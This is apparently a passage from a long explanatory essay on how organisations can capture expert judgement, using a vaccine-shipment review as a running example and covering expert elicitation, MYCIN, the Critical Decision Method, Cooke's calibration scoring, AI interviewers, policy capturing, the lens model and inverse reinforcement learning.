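| Work | Is the environment regular? | Does the expert get prompt, clear feedback? | Where intuition deserves trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine shipments | Yes, warmth weakens a given vaccine in a predictable way | Seldom, as a retest takes two weeks and most shipments never have one | On a misplaced logger, which a call to the depot can confirm that day, but not on a borderline loss of strength |
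| Anaesthesia | Largely, as drugs affect breathing and blood pressure in familiar ways | Yes during the operation, but not about harm that appears days later | On the patient's immediate condition |
| Loan approval | Only weakly, as few borrowers default and the warning signs are faint | No, defaults can take years and the bank learns nothing about people it refused | Hardly anywhere, so a formula should do better |
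| A rare nuclear fault | Yes, the physics is regular | No, an operator may never have met the fault | Only on faults that the operator has practised realistically |

Kahneman and Klein recommend replacing loan officers' judgement with algorithms, although a bank that trains a model on past loans has no repayment records for the applicants it turned away either. Their closest parallel to the nuclear fault is a fire in a skyscraper whose supports have lost their heat shielding. Firefighters know how buildings burn in general, but they have had no chance to learn how a building in that condition will burn.

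The vaccine row shows that the same person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. Kahneman and Klein believe this is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud. An organisation should therefore ask which of an expert's judgements to copy, rather than asking which expert to copy.

### When experts disagree

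If two experts give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, or the question has no single right answer. Organisations tend to underestimate how often this happens. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which an insurance company's underwriters independently priced the same cases. Executives expected differences of around 10%, but the median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price. A typical pair might set premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same customer.

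Experts also disagree with themselves. In a 2007 study by Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen, seven software professionals estimated how long tasks would take, and unknowingly estimated some of them twice. Their two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. Such inconsistency lowers accuracy. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a statistical model of each clinician's own judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

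The vaccine plant could measure both kinds of disagreement by giving five reviewers the same 60 old shipments and repeating 20 of them a month later. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 25% of shipments, and each reviewer changes her answer on 20% of the repeats. Most of the disagreement between colleagues is then inconsistency, because two reviewers with identical views would still disagree about as often as one reviewer disagrees with herself. If reviewers changed only 5% of their answers, the same 25% disagreement would mean that they hold different views.

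Copying one person's judgement can remove her inconsistency, but it preserves any mistake she makes consistently. Suppose one of the five reviewers wrongly believes that a logger near the door always reads too warm. While she handles a fifth of the shipments, her belief affects only those, and a colleague may notice that her decisions look odd. If the plant builds her belief into its AI, the mistake affects every shipment with a logger near the door, and her colleagues may start to treat the belief as fact.

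Asking several experts will not expose a mistake they all share, such as one from an outdated stability table. The plant still needs laboratory results to find it.

### Choosing what to capture

The plant can sort the reviewer's judgements by asking these questions about each one, in order:

1. **Could anyone ever find out whether the judgement was right?** If not, because it depends on how people weigh competing harms or on a future that nobody can check, leave it to discussion among those responsible. They can record the policy they agree on.
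2. **Are there many similar past cases with reliable outcomes?** If so, train a model on those outcomes rather than on the expert's opinions. Kahneman and Klein add that the model needs the right variables and conditions that are unlikely to change, and must be worth its cost. Test it against experts on new cases before replacing them.
3. **Have the experts had prompt, clear feedback in a regular environment, and do they beat a simple rule on old cases with known answers?** If so, capture the judgement from several of them and investigate where they differ. A score of 84 out of 100 against 82 for the rule is too close to justify the expense.
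4. **Does the judgement fail all these tests?** Treat the answer as unknown. Commission a laboratory test or an engineering analysis, and let people with different expertise discuss the case until better evidence exists.

For the vaccine shipment, the second question implies that a model should estimate the loss of strength, because the manufacturer can warm samples and measure them. Under the third, the reviewers' judgement about the signs of a misplaced temperature logger is worth capturing if they identify those signs better than a rule such as "query any jump of more than 3 °C in ten minutes". People need to discuss whether a shortage justifies releasing borderline doses, because a laboratory can measure how weak the doses are but not how much risk patients should bear.

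A nuclear fault that nobody has seen before falls under the fourth question. Klein's fire commanders faced a similar situation when an oil pumping station burned for a week. They had never dealt with a fire like it, so they made many decisions in consultation, sometimes over several hours, and eventually called in outside specialists.

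## Capturing judgement by questioning experts

Once the vaccine plant knows that its reviewers are good at spotting a misplaced temperature logger, it can ask them how they do it. Elicitation is any structured procedure for getting knowledge or probabilities from an expert. Programmers first tried it on a large scale in the 1970s and found that questioning the experts was harder than writing the programs.

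### MYCIN and the bottleneck

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies an expert's knowledge written down as rules. William van Melle prints one of them in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. In slightly plainer words, it reads:

> IF the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen,
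> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied the certainty of the rule's least certain condition by the rule's own factor. If a doctor was sure of the first two facts but only 0.7 certain about the oxygen, the evidence for *Bacteroides* came to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule about identity and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

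In a blind evaluation published in 1979, outside specialists rated MYCIN's treatment advice on ten meningitis cases acceptable 65% of the time, while the ratings for Stanford's own specialists ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. But hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

Writing the rules was slow. An expert stated a piece of knowledge in English, a programmer turned it into code, and the two of them ran cases to see what went wrong. MYCIN ended up with about 500 rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence, because computer scientists had to extract the rules from individual experts one at a time. Faster computers did not speed this up. In *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, Stefik and Conway (1982) add that the usual approach assumed someone already had the knowledge and could put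 it into words.

The next problem was keeping the rules up to date, which was harder than Van Melle expected. He thought a programmer could add or delete one rule without drastically affecting the rest, but MYCIN combined the evidence from different rules. If one rule supported *Bacteroides* at 0.42 and somebody added another that supported it at 0.5, the total rose to 0.71 (0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58), even though the expert who had chosen 0.42 knew nothing about the second rule.

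The rules also left out the reasons behind them, as William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight but did not record that the drug stains growing teeth, so a later programmer could not tell when an exception would be safe. Another rule checked the patient's age before asking about alcoholism, which kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A programmer who reordered the conditions could have removed that protection without noticing.

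These problems grew with the size of the system. Digital Equipment, a computer maker, configured customers' orders with XCON, which had more than 6,000 rules by 1987. About half of them changed every year. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the high expectations of the time with real projects and urged companies to choose their applications more carefully. A vaccine plant would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a rule about one carrier's loggers becomes wrong when the carrier buys new ones.

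### The Critical Decision Method

Asking experts for general rules tends to produce what is already in the manual. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes an alternative, the Critical Decision Method, which grew out of Klein's interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer takes the expert back through one difficult incident. The method is a form of cognitive task analysis, the study of the thinking behind skilled work.

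Interviewers deliberately ask about a difficult incident because expertise is easiest to see in unusual cases that only an experienced person could have handled. Experts do routine work so automatically that they have little to report about it, and in a completely new situation they are novices themselves.

The interviewer should read the manuals first. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, remarks that it would have made no sense to use up an expert's time on questions such as "What is limestone?" The interview then goes through these steps:

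1. **Choose a real incident.** It should be recent, usually from the past three months, and one that a less experienced person might have got wrong. The expert's own mistakes are also good material.
2. **Hear the whole story.** The expert tells it from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts only to clear something up.
3. **Build a timeline.** It records what happened and what the expert saw, knew and thought at each moment. The expert corrects it, which often brings back more details.
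4. **Probe each decision point.** This is any moment at which someone could have acted differently, even if the expert considered only one action. The interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, what else was possible, what information they lacked and which earlier cases came to mind.
5. **Ask what a novice would have done.** Experts often leave out a cue because it seems obvious, and they remember it when they have to explain where a beginner would go wrong.

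Klein and MacGregor warn against relying on "why" questions. Experts know less about their own thinking than such questions imply, and an expert who doesn't know the reason may supply a plausible one. Asking "What did you see?" is safer. Experts also recall dramatic incidents more easily than typical ones.

In one project, researchers interviewed paramedics and listed the cues the paramedics used to recognise heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared. The researchers used the list to plan a training video.

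### An interview at the vaccine plant

Suppose an interviewer asks the vaccine reviewer to recall a shipment that a new colleague might have misjudged. She picks one from six weeks ago. She says only that the logger recorded a peak of 19 °C, but the curve "looked wrong", so she phoned the depot and then released the doses. She and the interviewer then turn this account into a timeline.

| Time | What happened | What she noticed or thought |
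|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | She opened the logger file | The peak was far above the 8 °C limit |
| 09:12 | She enlarged the curve | The reading had jumped 11 °C in ten minutes, too fast for a full pallet |
| 09:15 | She phoned the depot | A worker remembered taking the logger out to scan it |
| 09:40 | She opened the file from a second logger | It had stayed below 7 °C |
| 09:45 | She released the doses | Only the first logger had been warm |

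The interviewer asks what else she saw on the curve at 09:12. She looks again and says that the reading fell as quickly as it had risen, a detail she had left out of her account. The interviewer then asks whether anything else could produce a curve like that. She says that a nearly empty box also warms and cools quickly, so she had checked that the pallet was full.

A novice, in her view, would have seen 19 °C and rejected the shipment. Someone with a year's experience might have made the opposite mistake, by believing the depot worker and releasing the doses without looking at the second logger. The interview yields this rule:

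> IF the reading rises by more than 3 °C in ten minutes and falls back about as fast, and the pallet is full,
> THEN the logger was probably outside the box. Call the depot, and release the doses only if a second logger stayed within limits. Otherwise order a retest.

The 3 °C figure is the weakest part of the rule. The reviewer had said only "too fast" until the interviewer pressed her for a number. The rule also rests on one incident and one reviewer, so the plant still has to test it on old shipments with known answers.

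Such interviews can also reveal shortcuts that no official procedure would contain. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of buildings downtown. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. In a regulated operation, someone with authority has to approve or forbid a shortcut like this, and they can't do so until they know about it.

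Putting a rule into a fixed format can also lose part of the expert's judgement. Klein and MacGregor criticise methods that force an expert's description into whatever structure the software needs. In Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment, novices scored 0.46 points below the experts when they used guidance that GPT-4o had to fit into three steps after learning from tutors' replies. Without that restriction, novices did about as well as the experts.

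### How much experts leave out

Three expert surgeons omitted about half the steps or more when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Share the surgeons left out |
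|---|---|---|
| Facts a surgeon needs to know | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. Prompting by an interviewer helped, but not enough, raising the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%.

Six surgeons and one operation are a small sample. The true gap may be larger, because the list came from interviews with surgeons and so lacks any step that none of them could describe.

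Even with prompting, one expert missed about a third of the steps on the list. If three experts each left out a third and their omissions were unrelated, only about 4% of the steps would be missing from all three interviews. But experts probably tend to forget the same steps, the ones they no longer have to think about. Watching or recording them at work can catch some of these steps.

### Turning judgement into probabilities

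According to the reviewer's rule, the logger was "probably" outside the box. To decide how much checking is worthwhile, the plant needs to know how many out of 100 shipments with such a curve had a misplaced logger. If nobody has kept records, it can only ask its experts for an estimate.

Nuclear regulators faced this problem early. A major American study of reactor accidents, published in 1990, had to rely on panels of experts to estimate quantities that nobody could measure safely, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. Food safety agencies have similar gaps in their data. The World Health Organization has used expert panels to estimate how much of each foodborne disease comes from meat, eggs, water and other sources. In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority issued guidance on how to run such panels.

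Experts usually give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% estimate for each unknown quantity. They think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5% estimate, an equal chance that it is above or below the 50% estimate, and a 5% chance that it is above the 95% estimate. The vaccine reviewer might answer 60, 80 and 95 shipments in 100.

Several experts will give different figures, and the main protocols differ in how they combine them.

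| | Cooke's method | Sheffield protocol | IDEA protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Experts answer alone, including test questions with known answers | Experts review the evidence and answer alone | Experts investigate and answer alone |
| Discussion | Usually about the questions and evidence, before the experts answer | A facilitator leads a discussion of their differences | Experts see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them |
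| Final answer | A weighted average, with more weight for those who did well on the test questions | One distribution that the group agrees on | An average of new private answers, usually with equal weights |
| Main weakness | Needs good test questions | A forceful member can sway the group | Treats strong and weak experts alike unless there are test questions |

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield protocol, in which a facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. The experts can keep their own opinions. This method preserves the reasons behind the answer, but the plant can't easily find out whether the group's judgement was good.

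IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence. Members then give a second answer in private, so a quiet member has less reason to follow a senior one. In a 2018 test by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' answers, and answers improved after discussion.

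### Cooke's calibration score

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, wanted to weight experts by evidence of how well they estimate. His method mixes the real questions with test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. At the vaccine plant, the organiser might test the experts by asking how many of last year's shipments from a certain carrier set off a temperature alarm.

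The three estimates divide the possible answers into four intervals. A well-calibrated expert's true answers should fall below the 5% estimate 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the 95% estimate 5% of the time. The score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern:

*C* = P( χ²₃ > 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) ), where *I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

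- *C* is the calibration score, between 0 and 1.
- *N* is the number of test questions.
- *p* is the list of expected shares: 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.
- *s* is the list of shares in which the true answers actually fell.
- *sᵢ* and *pᵢ* are the shares for interval *i*, Σ adds up the four intervals, and ln is the natural logarithm. An interval with no answers adds zero.
- *I*(*s*, *p*) measures the mismatch between the two lists, and is zero if they are identical.
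- χ²₃ is a random quantity with a chi-square distribution and three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals.
- P is the probability that this quantity exceeds 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*).

The score is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the pattern at least this badly by bad luck. Here are two experts with ten test questions each:

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | 2*N* × *I* | Score |
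|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Expert A is overconfident, since five of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine of them. Expert B has the best score possible with ten questions.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose A's information score is 1.6 and B's is 0.8. A's weight is 0.014 × 1.6 = 0.022 and B's is 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.66, so B gets 97% of the weight in the combined estimate even though A's ranges are more precise. Organisers often also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

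Ten questions are few for such a drastic result. If the true answer to just one question had fallen below B's 5% estimate instead of between B's 50% and 95% estimates, B's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

### Whether the weights hold up on new questions

Performance weights naturally look good on the test questions used to calculate them. The plant needs them to work on other questions, and researchers have argued since 2008 about whether they do. That year Robert Clemen recalculated the weights in 14 studies, leaving out one test question at a time and using it to check the result. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the studies, which could easily be chance.

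Cooke objected that this check is unfair to his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the check on that question. In 2017 he and Abigail Colson used a different check on 33 later studies. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

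In the 2017 result, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights on the new questions, and won because their ranges were much narrower. A plant that wants a usable estimate may accept poorer calibration in exchange for narrower ranges. If a true answer outside the range could lead it to release weak vaccine, equal weights are the more cautious choice. In either case the test questions are worth asking, because they can expose an expert like A, whom colleagues may have trusted for years.

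### Language models as interviewers

Interviews need a skilled interviewer for each expert, which is one reason for the bottleneck. A language model can interview hundreds of people at once. *Expert Mind* (2026), a design for preserving knowledge in the energy industry, combines structured interviews with recordings of experts thinking aloud as they solve problems. *NL2CA* (2025) automates the programmer's part by turning people's descriptions of their decisions into rules a computer can run.

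Models are good at collecting facts that people can state. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent questioned simulated employees to reconstruct the description of a company dataset. It recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the employee who was the original source. But this information was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't. The simulated employees had no habits they couldn't describe, so the study didn't test whether an agent can capture that kind of knowledge.

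Studies of AI interviewers with real people often measure something other than whether the interviewer learned what they knew. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling*, built an interviewer that adjusts its questions to how much the person seems to know. Participants found it satisfying and engaging, but that does not establish that it learned what they knew. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) argues that an interviewer has to control when and how deeply to probe, as well as ask fluent questions.

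*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports the most discouraging test. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict each person's answers.

| What GPT-5 had to go on | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
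| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| No model, just the other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

Follow-up questions that the interviewer adapted to each person worked no better than four fixed ones. Su and colleagues also used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to look for the cause of the errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which rarely show what someone would choose in a particular case.

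The participants were not experts, and the interviews explored their character rather than their work, so the result is weak evidence of how well an AI could conduct a Critical Decision Method interview. It does support Su and colleagues' recommendation to ask about specific past decisions. Their fixed questions already did this to some extent without improving the predictions, so the researchers suggest that the questions need to be even closer to the decisions of interest.

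### How leading questions distort the record

*SparkMe* (2026), a system for AI interviews, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. "What did you notice about the curve?" is not leading. "Was the logger near the door?" is leading because it mentions a door, which the reviewer can then add to her memory of the case. "Good catch, so you knew it was misplaced?" is leading because it praises her and assumes a certainty she may not have had.

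Samantha Chan and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 with 200 people who had watched a video of a crime. Some then answered a chatbot's questions, five of which were misleading, and the chatbot reinforced their wrong answers. They formed about 1.7 times as many false memories as people who answered the same misleading questions in a written survey, and over three times as many as people who had no interview. They still had the false memories a week later.

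An AI interviewer is prone to this because its training data covers so much of the subject. When an expert struggles for words, the interviewer can supply the textbook explanation, and the expert may accept it. The transcript then records that explanation as the expert's own.

The choice of questions can also cause distortion. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) examined interviews that researchers use to train models to detect depression. Models that read only the interviewer's prompts often matched or outperformed models that read only the participants' answers. If an AI interviewer asks about misplaced loggers only when it has already rated one as likely, a model trained on the transcripts may learn the interviewer's assessment instead of the reviewer's judgement.

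Instructions can reduce the problem. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) told its interviewer to stay neutral and to ask follow-up questions without steering people towards an answer. The vaccine plant should also check the transcripts, because a model may not follow such instructions every time. *SparkMe* includes a rubric that a language model uses to score each question for leading content. The plant could use it to mark every cue that the interviewer mentioned first, and keep those cues out of the rule until another reviewer brings them up unprompted.

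## Inferring judgement from experts' past decisions

Interviews can distort an expert's account of how she makes decisions, so a plant may prefer to study her past decisions. The vaccine plant already has a log of the shipments its reviewers released or rejected, along with the temperature readings they saw. With enough of these records, a model can learn to predict a reviewer's choices without her having to explain them.

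### Policy capturing

The oldest way to infer an expert's judgement from her decisions is policy capturing. Researchers ask her to rate many cases, each described by the same list of cues. They then use regression, a standard method of fitting a formula to data, to find her policy, meaning the cue weights that best reproduce her ratings. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed using such formulas to learn what was on "the corn judge's mind".

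Suppose the vaccine reviewer rates the risk of 200 old shipments from 0 to 100, and this formula fits her ratings best:

risk = 2 × hours above 8 °C + 3 × degrees by which the peak exceeded 8 °C

A shipment with nine warm hours and a peak of 14 °C scores 2 × 9 + 3 × 6 = 36. The formula gives that shipment the same score every time, whereas the reviewer might rate it 30 on a quiet Monday and 45 on a busy Friday.

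### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to a lens. On one side is the environment, here the true strength of the doses, and on the other is the person's judgement. Between them are the cues, which the Brunswik Society (2025) describes as typically imperfect indicators. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond used the model to study clinical judgement, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) explain in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. The lens model equation breaks a person's accuracy into parts:

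*rₐ* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

- *rₐ* is the reviewer's accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the laboratory results.
- *Rₑ* is the predictability of the environment. It measures how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the laboratory results.
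- *Rₛ* is her consistency. It measures how closely the weighted sum fitted to her ratings follows those ratings.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if she uses valid information that they miss, such as a phone call to the depot.

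If the formula replaces the reviewer, *Rₛ* becomes 1 and the second half of the equation becomes 0, so accuracy is *G* × *Rₑ*. The formula is therefore more accurate than she is if her inconsistency lowers accuracy by more than her extra information raises it.

### Models that beat their judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this in the study of 29 clinical psychologists that Kahneman and Klein cite. Each psychologist used 11 questionnaire scores per patient to judge how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to.

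For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *Rₑ* was 0.46, *Rₛ* was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The first term of the equation is then 0.24 and the second is 0.05, for a total of 0.29, compared with an actual average of 0.28. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Compared with the clinician, the formula gains 0.07 from perfect consistency and loses 0.05 by leaving out whatever else the clinician knew.

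The gain was small, but it persisted in new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave an accuracy of 0.35, which was better than modelling a typical clinician. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse (0.33), probably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The drawback of averaging is that every clinician has to judge every case.

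Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, also found that models of people's judgements were more accurate than the people themselves. Across 259 judgement tasks, people's accuracy averaged 0.55 and the estimated accuracy of the models averaged 0.64. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises. The models' advantage was smaller when people had more expertise or had to find the cues themselves, so a vaccine plant should expect a smaller gain.

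Dawes reports one apparent exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models of their judgement 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and 72% of the new models beat the officers they were modelled on. Sorting the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

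### What the expert's weights add

A captured policy may contain less expertise than it seems to. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table shows each method's average accuracy as a correlation.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
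|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students predicting other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Admissions committee predicting later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Volunteers estimating values set by an invented formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

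Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five studies. Dawes explains that formulas with the same cues tend to put cases in much the same order, whatever the exact weights. He concludes that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

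The vaccine plant should therefore compare its reviewer's policy with one that weights her cues equally. If the two perform equally well, the plant needs her list of cues but not her weights.

This argument assumes that each cue points the same way whatever the others show, which isn't true of the signs of a misplaced logger. A fast rise in temperature is alarming by itself but reassuring if the reading falls back just as fast and the pallet is full. A model must be more flexible to capture that judgement.

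### Imitation and goal inference

In imitation learning, a model learns to predict the expert's decision from everything in the record, including the whole temperature curve. It can find combinations of cues that nobody listed.

Like Goldberg's formulas, a model that imitates people can outperform them. *Transcendence* (2024) describes models that learned chess from records of human games and sometimes played better than any of the players in their data. This works like a majority vote. If seven reviewers in ten would retest a certain kind of shipment and the other three would wrongly release it, a model that always picks the most likely decision will order a retest every time.

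Goal inference, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the aims that would make the expert's decisions sensible. Suppose the log shows that the reviewer releases a shipment when the chance of weak doses, estimated from the stability data, is below 5%, and rejects it otherwise. At 5%, the expected harm from releasing the shipment must equal the expected harm from rejecting it, by her weighing. Since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1, she acts as if releasing weak vaccine were 19 times as bad as destroying good vaccine.

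| Method | What it learns from the log | What it does with a new vaccine that tolerates warmth better |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capturing | How much each warm hour and each degree counts against a shipment | Applies the old weights and rejects too much |
| Imitation | Which temperature curves she releases | Copies her decisions about the old vaccine and rejects too much |
| Goal inference | How she weighs a wrong release against a wrong rejection | Combines those weights with the new stability data |

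Goal inference adapts best, but it can get the reviewer's aims wrong. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes. If the reviewer releases batches only when the stability data imply a risk below 5%, she may trust the data and want the risk to be that low. Or she may think a wrong release only four times as bad, and so accept any risk below 20%, but believe that the true risk is four times what the data imply. Her decisions would be the same in both cases, so the plant can't tell from the log which explanation is right. But if she trusts the data on the new vaccine, the plant should release below 5% under the first explanation and below 20% under the second.

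### Turning tutors' replies into written steps

A language model can also turn expert decisions into written guidance that staff can read. In Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment, the fullest test so far, novices did better with steps that GPT-4o had drawn from experts' replies than with the experts' own account. Tutoring is not regulated and a poor answer does little harm, so the result is only weak evidence about medicine or banking.

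Cho and colleagues recruited 500 American adults with no experience of tutoring maths and randomly assigned them to five groups. They excluded people who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. Everyone saw three example conversations with expert replies, and four of the groups also received guidance. Each person then responded to five mistakes made by primary-school pupils. The table shows each group's size and how far its average score, out of 10, was below the best group's.

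| Guidance | Novices | Points behind the best group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's steps from the tutors' replies | 91 | – |
| The experts' own account, from interviews | 87 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the tutors' replies, limited to three | 94 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o's steps without seeing any replies | 85 | 0.57 |
| None | 99 | 0.93 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The best group scored about the same as the experts, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 points worse to 0.78 points better. The best group scored 0.82 points higher on care than the group with the experts' own account.

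GPT-4o scored usefulness less reliably than care. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and the rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.54 for usefulness and 0.79 for care. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, produced a similar pattern of scores, so the result does not depend on GPT-4o grading its own guidance.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. With the steps it had drawn from the tutors' replies, it scored 0.25 points higher than with the experts' account and 0.68 points higher than the experts. Steps drawn from only one to three exchanges gave unstable results. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, did worse with its own steps than with the experts' account.

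Some of the benefit may have had little to do with these experts. Replies based on general advice about correcting students, from two university teaching centres, had about the same overall score as replies based on GPT-4o's steps. But the replies based on GPT-4o's steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness, which suggests that GPT-4o learned something specific to maths from the tutors.

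The experts' account may also have been at a disadvantage because the novices had to choose from its lists of options themselves. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), which produced the account, found that GPT-4 wrote much more useful replies when given the choices experts had made for each mistake. The experts' skill may lie largely in making those choices.

A vaccine plant would have less to learn from. A tutor's reply shows how the tutor handled the mistake, but the plant's log may contain only the word "released". The plant would need a fuller record, including which files the reviewer opened, whom she called and what she learned.

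### Mistakes that all the experts share

Modelling experts does not remove a mistake they all share. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of models of experts, describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert closely matched their ratings. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield.

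Larger models have the same limitation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that the majority-vote effect depends on the experts' errors being uncorrelated. If every vaccine reviewer distrusts a small carrier because of one bad shipment years ago, a model trained on their decisions will reject too many of that carrier's shipments. Deleting the carrier's name may not help, because the model can identify the carrier from its route.

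### Cues that never reached the record

Suppose the log contains 40 shipments with a temperature spike. The reviewer phoned the depot about each one. She released 30 because someone had taken the logger out of the box, and rejected 10 because nobody had. The calls are not in the log, so a model trained on it to imitate her decisions can't distinguish the two groups. If the model always picks the most likely decision, it will release every such shipment, including the quarter that got warm.

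In the lens model, knowledge like this appears in *C*. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find their own cues and 0.03 where researchers supplied them, which suggests that people were using information the researchers had not recorded. The plant can start logging the calls now, but it can't recover those from past years.

### Outcomes nobody saw

If the plant trains a model on laboratory results instead of her decisions, the data will also have gaps, because her decisions determine which results exist. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this selective labels problem with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

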